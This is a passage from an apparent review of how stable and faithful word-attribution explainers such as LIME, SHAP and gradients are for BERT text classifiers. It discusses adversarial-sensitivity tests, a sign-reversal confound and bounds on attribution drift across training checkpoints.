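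Stability correlated more strongly with sensitivity (0.81, 0.52 and 0.69 for BERT on the same three datasets). This may be because the sensitivity test uses gradients to find the noise, which could favour explainers that also use them.

Ju and colleagues showed that a test's design can change which explainer does best. They compared three explainers of a BERT classifier for SST-2. When the test deleted the top-scoring words, leave-one-out did best, and it calculates its scores by deleting words. When the test replaced those words with likely alternatives, an explainer based on such replacements did best. Neither result shows which explainer is more faithful, because each test resembles the explainer that did best on it.

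More recent work has not produced a standard test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that conclusions about faithfulness can vary across tasks and models, so a relation between stability and faithfulness found in one setting may not hold in another.

### Should the explanation change when the prediction does?

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, reverse the usual stability test. They look for small edits that change the predicted class, on the grounds that the model's reasoning must then have changed too. A faithful explanation should change with it. They measure the change by

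$$d = 1 - \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is a version of Kendall's tau that can handle texts with different tokens. The distance is 0 for the same ranking, 0.5 on average for unrelated rankings and 1 for a reversed ranking. A higher value is better in this test. For BERT on SST-2, the averages were:

| Explainer | Synonyms | Misspellings | Changed names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
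| SHAP | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Gradient×input | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Vanilla gradients | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

(Changing names and numbers rarely altered a prediction, so the last column represents few texts.)

Vanilla gradients ranked last here but near the top in Yin and colleagues' stability test. Gradient explanations apparently stay much the same whether or not the prediction changes. This fits the random-head test, in which the scores depended more on the pretrained encoder than on what the classifier had learned.

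However, the class being explained probably accounts for part of the difference between explainers. Manna and Sett define the scores as explanations of the predicted class, which always changes in this test. In a two-class model, a word that supports "positive" counts against "negative". Signed scores of +2.0, +0.1 and −0.5 for the positive class could become −2.0, −0.1 and +0.5 for the negative class. This reverses the ranking and gives a distance of 1, even if the text and the model are the same. Vanilla gradients usually have no signs to reverse. LIME's distance of 0.74 corresponds to a tau of −0.48, about halfway between an unrelated ranking and a full reversal. On AG News, where a change of class doesn't necessarily reverse the scores, LIME's distances were lower, between 0.54 and 0.68.

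Explaining the same class before and after the edit would avoid this problem, but then a faithful explanation might not need to change much. Suppose a linear classifier scores the words in "funny but weak" as +1.5, 0 and −1.4, for a total of +0.1. If "droll" scores +0.5, replacing "funny" with it lowers the total to −0.9. The model now predicts the negative class with 71% probability, but the exact explanation ranks the three positions in the same order as before.

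Manna and Sett present their test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. This example suggests that with a fixed class it isn't strictly necessary either. An explainer could also pass both their test and a stability test without revealing anything about which words the model used. For example, it could rank words in the order they appear for every positive prediction and in reverse order for every negative one. In a two-class task, this ranking would be perfectly stable as long as the prediction stayed the same and would reverse completely when the prediction changed.

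### What high and low drift imply

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a more precise definition of faithfulness. Attribution scores must predict the effects of interventions, such as deleting a word, to within a tolerance $\xi$. Training must also have prepared the model for those interventions, so that the measured effects are not just reactions to strange input, but the definition does not require the scores to be stable.

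The definition does, however, limit how much a faithful score can change. Let $e_t$ be the effect of deleting token $t$ and $a_t$ its attribution score. If the score is within $\xi$ of the effect at two checkpoints, then

$$\big|e_t^{(2)} - e_t^{(1)}\big| - 2\xi \ \le\ \big|a_t^{(2)} - a_t^{(1)}\big| \ \le\ \big|e_t^{(2)} - e_t^{(1)}\big| + 2\xi$$

This derivation is not in the paper. Suppose that deleting "superb" lowers the output by 1.0 at an early checkpoint and by 0.2 at a late one. With a tolerance of 0.1, the word's score must change by between 0.6 and 1.0. If it changes by only 0.1, the explanation must be wrong for at least one checkpoint, and its low drift results from that error. The comparison requires scores in the same units as the output, before any normalising.

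High drift shows that the explanations from a single snapshot do not represent those from the rest of the run, unless the change is limited to words with scores near zero. This is true whether the model changed or the explainer was erratic. If a sampling explainer gives different scores for the same text and model, at least one of the scores must also be inaccurate. For example, if two estimates of a word's exact score differ by 0.4, at least one is off by 0.2 or more.

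Low drift means the explainer gave similar results at successive checkpoints, but those results could be wrong in the same way each time. If deleting "superb" lowers the output by 1.0 at two checkpoints and the explainer gives the word a score of zero at both, the drift is zero and the error is 1.0. Low drift is evidence that the model has settled only if the explainer's scores do change when the model is known to have changed, such as after it is given a new classification head or trained on a planted marker.
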